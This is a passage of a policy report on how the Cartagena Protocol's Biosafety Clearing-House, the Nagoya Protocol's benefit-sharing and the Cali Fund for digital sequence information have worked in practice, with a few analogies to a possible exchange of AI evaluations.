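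The Protocol's fifth five-yearly assessment, which the Parties prepared for their October 2026 meeting, may not settle the question either. Its main measure of completeness is the percentage of Parties that make the mandatory information available. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol*, this figure comes from the Parties' own answers in their national reports. Such answers can be unreliable. The secretariat's 2024 check found that three governments had reported notifying the clearing-house of accidents that do not appear on it. A government that wrongly believes it has posted everything would raise the percentage. The assessment also uses these answers in its overall measure of how many Parties comply with the Protocol.

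A second indicator, the share of decisions that come with a risk assessment, is more reliable because the secretariat takes it directly from the clearing-house, as of 31 December 2025. However, it leaves out decisions that governments have not posted.

In August 2026 a preparatory meeting in Nairobi adopted a recommendation on how countries were carrying out the Protocol, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2026). The Compliance Committee had asked the meeting to urge governments to post all the required information, specifically mentioning the accidents and illegal movements. The recommendation went to the Parties in Yerevan in October. The Convention on Biological Diversity's closing press release from that conference did not mention the clearing-house or the missing notices.

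## Which states are missing from the exchange, and why?

Many poorer countries belong to the Cartagena Protocol but have no complete biosafety law, so their officials make few decisions to post to the clearing-house. Several large exporters of modified crops, including the United States, have never joined the treaty. The two problems together are worse than either alone, because countries without their own law depend most on what exporters choose to tell them.

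### Who has a working biosafety system

Without a biosafety law, a government usually has no office with the power to demand notice from an exporter, order a risk assessment or refuse a shipment.

The fourth round of national reports gives the clearest regional picture. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020) compared governments' answers with those in their second reports, from around 2011. It found that 51 Parties, or 55 per cent, had fully introduced the measures the Protocol requires, seven more than before.

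| Region | All measures in place | Some in place | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 18 of 18 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 13 of 16 (81%) | 3 | 0 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 of 16 (63%) | 6 | 0 |
| Africa | 9 of 30 (30%) | 17 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 of 13 (8%) | 10 | 2 |

The secretariat published the regional figures only as percentages, so the counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit those percentages and add up to the totals. Some groups were so small that the 8 per cent for Latin America and the Caribbean is a single country. The answer "some in place" is also broad. A government with a strict law on crops but none on modified animals or microbes could reasonably choose it.

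The comparison probably makes the Parties look better prepared than they were. Only 99 of the 171 Parties had filed a complete fourth report by the January 2020 cut-off, and governments that cannot produce a report are unlikely to have better laws than those that can.

By June 2026, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Compliance Committee had asked 26 Parties without biosafety measures for a plan to adopt them. Ten were in Africa, eight in Asia and the Pacific, eight in Latin America and the Caribbean, and none in Europe. A few reported progress, with Kyrgyzstan adopting a law and the Gambia and Somalia taking partial measures. Yemen had planned to pass a law by the end of 2027 but told the secretariat that national circumstances were delaying it.

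Poverty does not explain every case. The 26 include the Bahamas, Kuwait and Oman, and Saudi Arabia has not named an authority to handle imports. These governments could afford a small biosafety office, so biosafety has probably not been a priority for them.

The regions also rank differently on national reports. By June 2026, 95 per cent of Parties in the Western European group and 91 per cent in the Eastern European group had filed their fifth report, compared with 63 per cent in Asia and the Pacific. The remaining 65 reports came from Africa and from Latin America and the Caribbean, about 79 per cent of the Parties there. Together, these two regions had the fewest complete laws but a higher reporting rate than Asia and the Pacific. Officials can write a report with a grant and some help, without needing parliament to pass a law.

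In the fourth reports, 94 per cent of Parties had permanent biosafety staff, and the share in Africa had risen by 17 percentage points since the second reports. But only 47 per cent of Parties thought they had enough staff, and the tally of fifth reports in late 2026 shows no sign of improvement. 58 per cent of Parties had a mechanism for budgeting for their biosafety system, and another 23 per cent had one "to some extent". Governments assessed themselves, and not always consistently. For example, 65 per cent said their institutions had adequate capacity for the Protocol's administrative work, though only 47 per cent said they had enough staff.

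### Training 112 countries to use a website

By 2004 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) was using money from the Global Environment Facility (GEF) to help more than a hundred governments draft national biosafety frameworks, the laws, offices and procedures for dealing with modified organisms. That year it added a project to train officials to use the Biosafety Clearing-House. *Terminal Evaluation of project GF/6010-04-02 (4771) GFL/2328-2716-4771* (Navajas 2009), written for UNEP by an outside consultant, assessed the project's first phase. That phase cost US$14.9 million, of which the GEF paid $13.5 million. The United States, Canada, Germany, UNEP and others contributed the rest in kind.

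The project started with 50 countries and ended with 112, including 46 in Africa. Only countries that had taken part in the earlier project on frameworks could join. Each government then signed a memorandum on its training plans and equipment, and received a grant of about $46,000, three-quarters of it in advance.

UNEP recruited regional advisers, some specialising in biosafety and others in IT. They trained people in each country, who then ran workshops for officials, researchers, companies and campaigners. Participants practised on cases such as a customs officer receiving the documents for a shipment of modified maize, or a journalist investigating a possible illegal shipment. By October 2008 the project had trained 3,160 people from 139 countries, or about 23 per country.

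Navajas thought UNEP had run the project well. The training materials were excellent, and every participating country could connect to the site. But he found that most of the countries were still not meeting their obligations. With the project's help, governments had posted contact details, workshop reports and whatever laws they had, but few had posted decisions or risk assessments, because few were making any.

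Much of what people learned was then lost. A country typically held six to eight workshops over a year or two, and many of the officials who attended later changed jobs. Governments usually spent more of the grant on computers than on training, but in the countries Navajas visited where the project had finished, officials hardly used those computers for biosafety. The regional network was also breaking up. The training materials lasted best because they stayed online for anyone to use.

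The evaluator asked whether UNEP had run the project too early in countries without a working biosafety system, and whether a general rise in awareness was worth the money. His evidence was limited because he visited only five countries, interviewed officials in a sixth by phone, and got very few replies to his questionnaire. However, UNEP's evaluation office had chosen the countries in consultation with the project's manager, so the sample was probably not biased against the project.

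Navajas advised donors to help countries with laws, official mandates and coordination between ministries before giving them more technical training. Seventeen years later, in June 2026, the Compliance Committee recommended inviting the GEF to provide money specifically for biosafety laws, and described the support available so far as limited.

Participation can also fall, even in something as basic as national reports. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, 65 per cent of Parties filed the first report, 95 per cent the second and 92 per cent the third, but only 79 per cent had filed the fourth by September 2022. The rate recovered to 86 per cent for the fifth report in November 2026, still below the rates for the second and third.

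Judging from the GEF project, teaching officials to search a database of AI evaluations would probably do little good in a country where no office has to make decisions about AI models.

### Using the site without posting on it

A country that posts nothing can still benefit from what others post. Officials in Albania, Belize, Guatemala and Uruguay told Navajas that they had read other countries' laws on the site while writing or amending their own. Mongolia used the site, along with advice from project staff, to prepare the biosafety law it passed in 2008. A group representing Uruguay's grain exporters looked up other countries' decisions and legal guidelines to find out which modified crops customers would accept. In Albania and Ethiopia, campaign groups used the records for research and advocacy.

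These are real benefits, but none of his examples involves an importing government reading another country's risk assessment before deciding on a shipment, which was a central purpose of the site. Most of the countries he studied weren't making such decisions, so their officials had no reason to use the site that way.

The traffic figures are less informative. Average daily visitors rose from 309 in March 2004 to 878 in March 2009, and daily page views increased about fivefold. But visits from individual countries tended to decline after their project activities ended, and the totals do not show who the visitors were or what they did with the records. The fifth assessment of the Protocol has the same limitation because, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House, it measures use by the number of active users and visits. A student who opens ten records would therefore count for more than an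 official who bases an import decision on one.

Other organisations have also built databases of the same information. In June 2026 ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops, launched a database of African countries' crop approvals and import, export and transit rules. ISAAA's *Africa-based Biotech and Biosafety Information Portal Launched* (2026) describes the database's aim as making regulatory data easier to find, understand and use. There would be less need for such a database if the clearing-house's African records were complete and easy to follow. But African governments have no treaty duty to keep ISAAA's database complete, and an official looking for reasons to refuse a crop might want a source with no stake in the decision.

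### Do some countries simply have nothing to post?

A government that receives no applications to import modified seed has no decisions to post, so its empty record is accurate. Many governments are in this position. In the fourth national reports, only 19 Parties, or 21 per cent, said they had received a notice about an import for release into the environment, and only 15 had decided on one. Seven of the 15 had approved an import with conditions, two had approved one without conditions, and two had refused one.

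Some countries in Navajas's evaluation fit this explanation. Belize did not import modified farm crops, so it had done no risk assessments on them. Uruguay had suspended decisions on modified organisms for two years while it worked on a new law.

So the small number of seed decisions on the site is partly to be expected, and not every country without any should be counted as a failure. But a lack of applications does not explain the gaps that the secretariat found in 2024, because the secretariat counted only Parties that had reported decisions. A lack of applications also does not excuse a government from posting its laws or naming a contact for accidents.

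A government may also make no decisions because its regulation is weak, even though modified organisms are arriving. This was the case in Mongolia and Ethiopia. Mongolia imported almost 70 per cent of its food and feed, and Navajas reported that modified organisms entered undetected because the country lacked the technical capacity and border controls to monitor them. Ethiopia received food aid that contained modified organisms, and it did not monitor grain and seed from Kenya and southern Africa. Its parliament had not yet acted on a draft biosafety law.

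Someone who looks up a country on the clearing-house cannot easily tell these situations apart. Governments say in their national reports whether they received any applications, but they file these only every few years. A short yearly entry confirming that a country had received no applications would make an empty record easier to interpret. It would not help with Mongolia's problem, since officials can report only the shipments they know about.

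### Exporters outside the treaty

The United States, which grows more modified crops than any other country, cannot join the Cartagena Protocol because it signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1993 but never ratified it. Argentina, Australia and Canada, which also export modified crops, are Parties to the Convention and could join the Protocol. Argentina and Canada have signed it but not ratified it, and Australia never signed.

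Some countries that export modified crops have still joined the Protocol. Brazil, Paraguay and South Africa are Parties, and Uruguay has joined since Navajas described it as an important exporter outside the Protocol.

The Protocol covers non-Parties in one short article, Article 24 of the treaty text published by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. Trade between Parties and non-Parties must be consistent with the Protocol's objective. Parties may make separate agreements with non-Parties, and must encourage them to join and contribute information to the clearing-house.

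The United States and Canada have voluntarily posted some of their approvals and helped others to use the site. Staff from the US State Department and the US Geological Survey worked on workshops and training materials for the GEF project, and Canada's environment ministry supported workshops to set up regional sites in the South Pacific and the Caribbean. Exporters have a commercial reason to support the site, because an importing government may decide sooner if it can find an existing approval and risk assessment.

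Voluntary posting still leaves importers without several protections:

- An American approval of a crop for food or feed does not start the fifteen-day deadline for telling other countries, so a missing record could mean either that the United States has not approved the crop or that nobody posted the approval.
- The Protocol cannot require the American government to notify an importing country before a first shipment of seed, or to hold the exporter legally responsible for accurate information.
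- If a modified plant spreads across a border from a non-Party, that country has no duty under the Protocol to warn its neighbours or the clearing-house.
- A Party that finds an illegal shipment has no right under the Protocol to make a non-Party take it back.
- The Compliance Committee cannot pursue a non-Party for a missing record.

Importers can still find some of the missing information. American regulators publish many of their decisions on their own websites. Parties must also post their decisions about American crops on the exchange, so if Japan or the European Union approves an American maize, other importers should be able to find an assessment of it. Importers are most exposed to crops that only the United States has approved, and to experimental varieties that no other government has examined.

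An AI exchange could not rely nearly as much on other importers' assessments, although this too is an inference. Japan can grow American maize in its own trial plots, but a government that wants to test an unreleased AI model needs the developer's permission.

An importing government can also protect itself by legally requiring foreign companies to notify it and submit a risk assessment, even if their home country is not a Party. In the fourth national reports, 66 per cent of Parties legally required exporters to notify them before shipping modified organisms covered by the consent procedure, and another 10 per cent did so to some extent. But 23 Parties had no such requirement, so an American seed company had no duty to notify them under either the Protocol or their own laws. Those governments would find in the clearing-house only what the United States had chosen to post.

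## What has the Nagoya Protocol's benefit-sharing delivered?

Governments that have reported on the Nagoya Protocol say they have received about $54 million under their benefit-sharing laws, including about $35 million in India. Many more countries received training, research results or equipment than received money. Payments come at the end of a long series of steps, and most countries have only some of those steps working.

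### From permission to payment

Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to develop a skin cream from a shrub that grows in Ethiopia. It needs Ethiopia's prior informed consent, so it tells the competent authority what it wants to collect and why, and waits for permission. Of the Parties that answered a question about consent in their national reports, 74 require it in at least some cases and 21 do not, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026). Common exemptions include non-commercial research, goods traded in bulk and crops that another treaty covers.

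The company then negotiates a contract, known as mutually agreed terms, that sets out what it will give in return. One Ethiopian agreement included $50,000 in advance, $2,000 a year for a licence and 3.5 per cent of net profits. If an Indigenous or local community has rights over the plant, or knowledge about how to use it, the community may also have to consent.

Ethiopia issues a permit and posts it on the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House, where it becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The company can show this certificate abroad as proof that it had permission and agreed to terms.

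In the last step, an office in the country where the company works, called a checkpoint, asks users where their genetic material came from and whether they had permission to take it. The European Union collects declarations from researchers during their research and from companies in the final stage of product development. Other countries use patent offices, customs or research funders as checkpoints. The checkpoint can then post a notice, called a checkpoint communiqué, on the clearing-house. Ethiopia would learn that somebody is using its shrub and could compare the notice with the contract.

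This is a more demanding system than the Biosafety Clearing-House, where one government's risk assessment is useful even if nobody else posts anything. A certificate from Ethiopia does little for Ethiopia unless an office in France checks for it and reports back. The secretariat's figures for March 2026, when the Protocol had 142 Parties, show how few countries complete the later steps:

| Step | Number of Parties |
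|---|---|
| Has laws, rules or policies on access and benefit-sharing | 110 |
| Has an authority that can grant access | 105 |
| Has issued permits | 64 |
| Has posted permits as certificates | 34 |
| Has set up a checkpoint | 65 |
| Has a checkpoint that received information from users | 33 |
| Has posted a checkpoint notice | 15 |

The clearing-house now holds 6,269 certificates and 371 checkpoint notices, up from 146 certificates and no notices in February 2018. Governments reported issuing about 24,000 permits in all, but some were ordinary export permits and others came without a contract, so not every permit without a certificate is a lapse.

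68 Parties have not posted information that they hold and should have posted. They gave much the same reasons as governments do for gaps in the biosafety records, including staff turnover and low priority. The secretariat was not entirely persuaded. In its key findings, which appear in IIFB's *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026), it points out that most of these governments managed to file a national report, so they have the capacity to post.

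### What governments reported receiving

The first full national reports were due on 28 February 2026. The ABS Clearing-House's *National Report on the Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol* lists reports from 112 of the 142 Parties required to submit one. Interim reports that governments filed in 2017 gave no conclusive figures on monetary benefits.

In July 2026 Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling, published totals from the 103 reports that countries had filed by then. They found that 65 of these countries had national laws on access and benefit-sharing, and 22 of the 65 had received money. The others reported zero or left the question blank. The 22 had received about $50 million for genetic resources and about $4 million for traditional knowledge, such as a community's knowledge of a medicinal plant.

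The reports cover about eight and a half years on average. The firm puts the combined income at $6.2 million a year, or about $280,000 for each country that received anything. Spread over all 65 countries with laws, it comes to about $96,000 each. Five countries received 92 per cent of the total:

| Country | Total reported | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | 8 years 2 months | $4.2 million |
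| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | 7 years 2 months | $742,000 |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | 7 years 8 months | $600,000 |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | 7 years | $340,000 |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | 25 years | $80,000 |

The other 17 countries received about $4.6 million in total, or roughly $30,000 a year each, which might pay for one or two officials in a poorer country. Without India, the average for the countries that received money would fall from $280,000 to a little over $100,000 a year.

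Covington advises companies on complying with these laws, so it has an interest in how people read the figures. The secretariat's own synthesis, prepared for the August 2026 meeting of the Convention's Subsidiary Body on Implementation (SBI-7), gives nearly the same total. It used the 96 reports filed by 9 March 2026 and other reports governments had filed under the Convention. Of the 28 Parties that said they had received money, 23 gave amounts, totalling about $53 million. The figures for India, Costa Rica and South Africa are almost identical to Covington's.

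The close match suggests that the lawyers read the reports correctly, but it does not show that the reports are accurate, since both totals depend on what governments wrote. Governments used different currencies, periods and definitions, and sometimes gave one amount in their Nagoya report and another in their Convention report. The secretariat's $53 million is the midpoint between a low and a high reading.

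Some payments are certainly missing from the reported figures. The Republic of Korea keeps its figures confidential to protect companies' trade secrets. South Africa left out money that companies paid directly to the people who harvest the plants. Many governments have no system for tracking payments, so a blank answer may mean that nobody knows. Brazil's figure, however, overstates what the Protocol has delivered, because it covers 25 years that began long before the Protocol took effect in 2014.

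Neither total separates foreign companies from domestic ones. South Africa and Madagascar, for example, apply the same rules to both. The 1992 bargain was meant to move money from richer countries to poorer ones, and the amount that moved this way could therefore be much less than $54 million.

The most common payments were access fees or other upfront sums, which 22 Parties reported. Only 12 reported milestone payments, royalties or licence fees, which depend on a product's progress. Ten Parties said they received money for traditional knowledge. Bhutan, one of the few to give details, received $35,539, of which $29,096 went directly to the community groups that provided the plants and the knowledge.

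It is also unclear how much of the money reaches conservation. Van Vooren and Gevrenova found that Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration between 2020 and May 2025, which they compare with the $2.0 million Brazil has received. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the costs cover about five years and the income covers 25. The costs also leave out the taxpayer-funded officials who review applications and enforce the law. In a country that receives $30,000 a year, the system may well cost more than it brings in.

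India's benefit-sharing is better documented than most countries'. The government says payments have reached 10,414 local biodiversity committees and more than 210 individual claimants. According to Down To Earth's *Centre releases insights from first national report on Nagoya Protocol*, India's first national report on the protocol was hard to follow, and the environment ministry later published insights from it, with 12 case studies.

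### Training, joint research and equipment

Non-monetary benefits are much more common. Of the 74 Parties that require consent, 59 reported receiving some, according to the CBD Secretariat. Most of them reported information or research results (56 Parties), joint research or publications (51) and training (47). Only 32 reported access to technology.

These benefits can be substantial. Malawi gained DNA sequencing equipment and a mobile laboratory through partnerships with British research institutions. Malawian researchers learned genomic analysis at home and abroad, and the partners funded several doctoral students and paid master's students' tuition and research costs. In the Comoros, the Spanish drug company PharmaMar trained divers and specialists in identifying species, provided laboratory equipment and paid for doctoral studies as part of its research on marine invertebrates. Costa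 Rica has received 99 completed research projects and 33 scientific publications since 2020.

Some agreements have also helped the places where the plants grow. In Ethiopia, a company's interest in East African sandalwood led to new nurseries that restore the tree to rangelands. The project created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for electricity to pump water to one village around the clock.

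The value of these benefits is hard to judge. A government counts as having benefited whether it received one journal article or a laboratory. Some of the help might have come anyway, because universities and donors ran joint projects with poorer countries long before the Protocol. The secretariat acknowledges that technology reaches countries through ordinary research cooperation as well as through benefit-sharing contracts, and it wants governments to record the quality and value of what they receive.

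Timing probably explains part of the difference between money and training. A researcher can train a local student during fieldwork, while royalties come only after a product sells. Most permits also cover non-commercial research, which may never lead to a product. The same might happen if AI developers promised poorer countries both training and a share of profits, though this is an inference from a very different industry.

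### High costs or weak enforcement?

People who work with these laws disagree about why the sums are so small. Industry lawyers blame the cost of compliance. Countries that provide genetic resources worry that companies use their plants and microbes abroad without anybody checking.

The lawyers Van Vooren and Gevrenova say that more than 100 countries now have their own rules, so a large company needs lawyers, tracking systems and internal procedures to comply. They estimate that this costs a large company between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year, and a few companies more than $10 million. If that is right, a handful of companies spend more on compliance than all the reporting countries together receive. Van Vooren and Gevrenova conclude that companies are trying to obey the law, and that the system uses up money that could have gone to conservation.

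These cost figures come from the firm's own practice, and it does not publish the underlying data. Its clients care enough about compliance to hire a law firm. A company that takes samples without asking would not be among them, so the figures cannot show that avoidance is rare.

There is independent evidence, however, that the rules are hard to follow. The secretariat found that users struggle with differences between national laws in scope, definitions and procedures. Only 30 Parties had posted their procedures on the clearing-house, and 11 had posted model contracts. Britain found its criteria for deciding which research falls under the Protocol so complex that officials built an automated tool, which has sorted 62,973 projects. Peru sets the payment for traditional knowledge at 15 per cent of net sales. Users have told it that this is too high, and it thinks the rate may be one reason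 negotiations have been difficult.

Provider governments can also be slow to answer. When German officials suspected that users had broken another country's rules, they asked that country whether its law applied. Some focal points never replied, and Germany had to drop the cases.

The evidence for weak enforcement comes mainly from the checkpoints. Among the Western European and other industrialised Parties, where many of the companies work, 94 per cent have set one up, compared with 35 per cent in Africa and 27 per cent in Asia and the Pacific. But across all regions, only 33 Parties have a checkpoint that has received any information, and 15 have posted a notice. The United States is not a Party, so it has no duty to set up a checkpoint.

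Penalties are rare as well. Of the 78 Parties with measures to make users respect other countries' laws, 19 had dealt with a breach. Germany imposed fines in two cases and in others let users obtain the missing documents afterwards. Britain sent 12 letters of advice. Most other governments said they had come across no breaches, which could mean that users comply or that officials are not looking. Nobody seems to have counted the products on the market that use another country's genetic resources without an agreement, though that number would help most to settle the dispute.

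The two problems can also make each other worse. According to the secretariat's findings for SBI-7, some countries fear misuse once samples leave their territory, so they write stricter access rules and build their own tracking systems. Those rules raise the costs that companies complain about. In *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol*, Germany's federal nature agency (BfN) blamed the failures of benefit-sharing before the Protocol on restrictive rules in provider countries, missing compliance measures in user countries, and the vague and often voluntary provisions of the original Convention. The Protocol's text fixed much of the vagueness, but the other two complaints have lasted.

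Costa Rica's experience suggests another explanation: some industries were never going to pay much soon. The commercial agreements it began making in the 1990s, mostly with drug companies, brought in little. Over the last decade it has worked with makers of cosmetics, plant-based medicines and food supplements, whose products reach the market faster. Costa Rica has now received the second-highest total of any country, although India has received more than six times as much.

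The secretariat's draft decision for the Parties tried to address both complaints by urging governments to publish step-by-step procedures with standard forms and to get their checkpoints working. Many countries will need money to do either. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that the long-running divide over who should provide it resurfaced in Nairobi in August, when delegates discussed the review. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) records that the meeting adopted a recommendation on the Protocol, which went to the Parties in Yerevan.

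Van Vooren and Gevrenova doubt that better procedures would be enough. They compare the $54 million with an estimated global shortfall of $200 billion a year in biodiversity spending, and argue that thousands of separate contracts can never close that gap. They acknowledge that this is a hard test for a system designed to make individual deals fair. They would prefer a single pooled arrangement for companies that use digital sequence information, the genetic data held in databases. Van Vooren sits on that arrangement's steering committee as the industry representative.

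## Why is the Cali Fund nearly empty?

The Cali Fund had collected $7,085 by October 2026, about twenty months after it opened. Governments created it so that companies profiting from genetic data in databases would share some of the money with developing countries, and with the Indigenous peoples and local communities who look after much of the world's biodiversity. But no company has to pay, and those that do get little legal protection in return.

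### How databases got round the permits

Digital sequence information (DSI) includes data such as the order of the letters in a plant's DNA, but its boundaries are still vague. The 2022 decision on sharing the benefits from DSI does not define the term, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law.

The Nagoya Protocol's permits only work if a company needs the physical plant. Suppose a university team gets Ethiopia's permission to collect a shrub for basic research, sequences its genes and uploads the sequences to GenBank, a public database. A company in another country can then download the gene for a useful compound, insert it into yeast and produce the compound without touching the shrub or contacting an Ethiopian official. Ethiopia could forbid the upload in its contract with the university, but then other scientists would lose access to the data too.

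Governments drafted the Protocol when this kind of biology was still new. Van Vooren and Gevrenova write in *Resolving Access and Benefit-Sharing from biodiversity* that some countries came to see DSI as a new form of "biopiracy", the taking of genetic resources without permission or payment. In 2016 the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) agreed to consider the problem. In 2019, four peer-reviewed studies examined what DSI is, whether anyone can trace it, which databases hold it and which national laws cover it. According to the two lawyers, experts and diplomats broadly agreed that contracts between one country and one user did not suit digital data.

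One reason is that a single sequence is rarely worth much by itself. Researchers usually learn what a gene does by comparing it with many others, and AI tools that predict protein shapes, such as Google's AlphaFold, were also trained on large amounts of data. A company that designs an enzyme after comparing sequences from sixty countries can't easily say how much each country contributed. Under the Nagoya model, it might need sixty permits and owe sixty payments for one product. Many database entries don't even record where the organism came from.

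An expert group proposed several alternatives. Users could pay a flat subscription. They could accept a contract each time they downloaded data from a database. Or the data could stay open, and a company would pay only when it used a sequence commercially or sold a product based on it. In each case the money would go into a global pool, so nobody would have to trace a sequence back to its country of origin.

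### One fund in place of many contracts

In December 2022, at their meeting in Montreal, the Parties adopted decision 15/9, which created a multilateral mechanism, meaning a single arrangement for all countries, with a fund attached. They set ten requirements for the mechanism, including that it bring in more than it cost, give users legal certainty and not hinder research. Van Vooren and Gevrenova report that an earlier draft stated a preference for the multilateral approach over the Nagoya Protocol's separate contracts, but that negotiators deleted this wording.

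The Parties agreed on how the fund would work two years later in Cali, Colombia. Their decision, the CBD's *16/2. Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), covers sequences that are publicly available, not restricted by contract, and not already covered by another treaty's benefit-sharing rules.

Companies "should" contribute if they benefit directly or indirectly from DSI and are large enough. A company is large enough if it exceeds two of these three thresholds, averaged over three years:

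- $20 million in total assets
- $50 million in annual sales
- $5 million in annual profit

The indicative rate is 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue. The listed sectors include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, food supplements, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, laboratory equipment and data services related to DSI, including AI. Companies in these sectors that don't use DSI owe nothing. Public databases, universities and public research institutes aren't expected to pay either, though all users should share other benefits, such as training.

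A hypothetical cosmetics company with $250 million in assets, $400 million in sales and $30 million in profit would exceed all three thresholds. One per cent of its profit is $300,000, and 0.1 per cent of its revenue is $400,000. The decision does not specify who chooses between the two, but if the company can, it will pay on profit whenever its profit margin is below 10 per cent, and pay nothing in a year with no profit.

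Van Vooren and Gevrenova read the revenue rate as applying to the company's total revenue. So even if only one product used DSI, a face cream that brought in $8 million, the company would still pay $300,000 or $400,000, compared with $8,000 if the charge were 0.1 per cent of the cream's revenue alone. The Parties had agreed in Cali to explore charges based on products and services, but the company-wide rate came first. It is much simpler to administer, because nobody has to establish which products used which data.

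At least half of the money should go to the self-identified needs of Indigenous peoples and local communities, where national circumstances and laws allow. A UN office that manages trust funds administers the money, and a 24-member steering committee oversees it. Fifteen members come from governments, seven from Indigenous peoples and local communities, and two from UN bodies, and the committee decides by consensus. Companies, scientists and campaign groups have two observers each.

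### What has arrived

The fund's $7,085 came from three companies: TierraViva AI and Prozomix in Britain, and E-BIOM in Belgium. Two others had pledged a further $3,571. Agence France-Presse reported these figures during the Yerevan conference, according to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026).

The amounts suggest that none of the companies the Parties expected to contribute has paid. If the three contributors paid 0.1 per cent of their revenue, their combined revenue was about $7 million, well below the $50 million threshold for a single company. If they paid 1 per cent of their profit, their combined profit was about $700,000. They were probably small businesses, although a larger company with very little profit could also have paid this little.

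A preparatory document for the conference suggested that the listed sectors could provide $1 billion a year. At the indicative rates, that would require full payment from companies with a combined $1 trillion in revenue or $100 billion in profit. The estimate therefore depends on near-universal participation, and a voluntary fund was never likely to collect that much.

Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank on sustainable development, cautioned that early receipts can't show whether the fund will succeed. Her caution is fair, since the Parties had not settled the final rates or the legal value of the certificates, and a finance director might sensibly wait for both. But the Cali Fund's receipts are also far below the payments under the Nagoya Protocol, which were disappointing at about $54 million. The receipts come to about $295 for each member of the fund's steering committee, too little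 to cover one in-person meeting. Germany, Norway, Britain and the European Union have paid for much of the work of setting up the system.

### Why companies hold back

The most obvious reason is that payment is voluntary. When the Parties adopted decision 16/2, Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) noted that it had non-binding elements and only an indicative basis for payments. The Parties invited governments to encourage companies to pay, through laws or other measures, but didn't require governments to do this. Pakhi Das, a policy adviser at the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet, told Agence France-Presse that no country has such a law or is considering one.

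Van Vooren and Gevrenova argued that a European directive on corporate due diligence, which requires large companies to check for harm linked to their business, could make the payments enforceable in practice. This is also why they discuss whether the charge is really a tax. A diplomat from an EU country told them to think of it as a fee, or as an invitation to contribute to a worthy goal. Companies seem to treat it as an invitation, since the fund has received little money so far.

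Landry pointed to competition. Companies that pay may worry about rivals that have no reason to. The cosmetics company above would pay $300,000, or 1 per cent of its profit, which is unlikely to put it at a serious disadvantage. But the payment may be harder to justify to shareholders if no competitor pays and nothing happens to companies that refuse.

Companies also say they don't know what their payments would get them. A contributor should receive a certificate for each year it pays, which frees it from any further payment under the global mechanism for that year. But the certificate does not bind national authorities. The Parties invited each other to align their national laws with the mechanism so that users would not face duplicate claims, yet they also stated that the mechanism was "without prejudice to" those laws.

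A company that has paid the Cali Fund could still face claims from a country whose law requires payment for the use of any sequence from its plants. That country's regulator could ignore the company's certificate from the fund and demand payment or impose a penalty. Van Vooren and Gevrenova add that separate treaties on crops and on the high seas could lead to further claims for the same data. They call this arrangement, in which a company has to deal with both global and national bodies, a "hybrid system". They think a global system should involve a single authorisation and a single payment.

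Their clients would benefit from that change, but WWF-India, which has no such interest, also reported hesitation among companies. Vishaish Uppal, one of its directors, said companies want safeguards on how the fund spends their money. Guilherme Cintra, who works on innovation policy at the pharmaceutical industry's international federation, made a broader complaint. He said the mechanism overlaps with existing law and misjudges how companies use genetic data to find drugs. He denied that low participation meant a weak commitment to biodiversity. The overlap is real, but the federation's members would owe some of the largest sums, so his account of their motives is hardly neutral.

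Developing countries deliberately kept their national claims. The Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that supports their positions, describes this as a successful fight to keep control of the benefit-sharing rules. In *COP16*, an article for the network, Ramakrishnan and Lim (2024) wrote that these countries had "valiantly defended" their sovereign rights over publicly available sequence data. Their position makes sense, because a government that gave up its claims would be left with a share of whatever companies chose to donate, which so far is almost nothing.

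Before they pay, companies want governments to recognise the certificates, but governments have little reason to recognise them while the fund has no money to share. A country could test the companies' argument by giving the certificates legal force at home and seeing whether contributions increased. No country seems to have tried this, so it is hard to tell whether legal uncertainty is the main obstacle or an excuse not to pay.

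### What changed in Yerevan

According to the Third World Network, the Parties were due to confirm or change the size thresholds and contribution rates at their October 2026 meeting in Yerevan. They were also due to adopt a formula for dividing the money.

Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major negotiating texts in Yerevan while the fund was "nearly empty". The conference president's draft decision on the fund, the CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would leave most of the difficult questions until the next meeting, in Ecuador in 2028. Negotiators may have changed details before adopting it.

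The draft reaffirms the indicative rates from Cali. The Parties had commissioned a study of how much money the rates would raise and how they would affect competitiveness, which a subsidiary body would consider later under the draft. If funding was available, a new working group open to all countries would develop the mechanism further. The group would look at charges based on products and services, which might suit a company that uses DSI in only part of its business.

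Governments and others would also send in their views on what "direct and indirect use" of DSI means, because the definition determines who should pay. A drug company that searches a gene database uses DSI directly. It is less clear whether a company does so if it only uses software that someone else trained on sequence data.

The draft supports issuing certificates each year on a transitional basis, to encourage payment and gain experience before a review in 2028. Only companies that pay money at the indicative rates would get one. The steering committee would continue working on what the certificates mean in law, and Parties would explain what they would have to change at home to give them legal effect. In the meantime, no national authority would have to accept a contributor's certificate, which was the companies' original complaint.

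Varshney (2026), in *CBD COP17*, an article for the Indian magazine Down To Earth, judged that the whole conference produced little more than postponed decisions. That fairly describes the draft on the Cali Fund. At the close of the conference, the Convention on Biological Diversity announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding from sources such as the Global Environment Facility, but its press release did not mention the Cali Fund.

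### How $150 million would be divided

The draft includes a temporary formula for payouts. The steering committee could use it before 2028, but only once the fund held $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received by October 2026. The committee's authority to use the formula would lapse at the end of the 2028 meeting.

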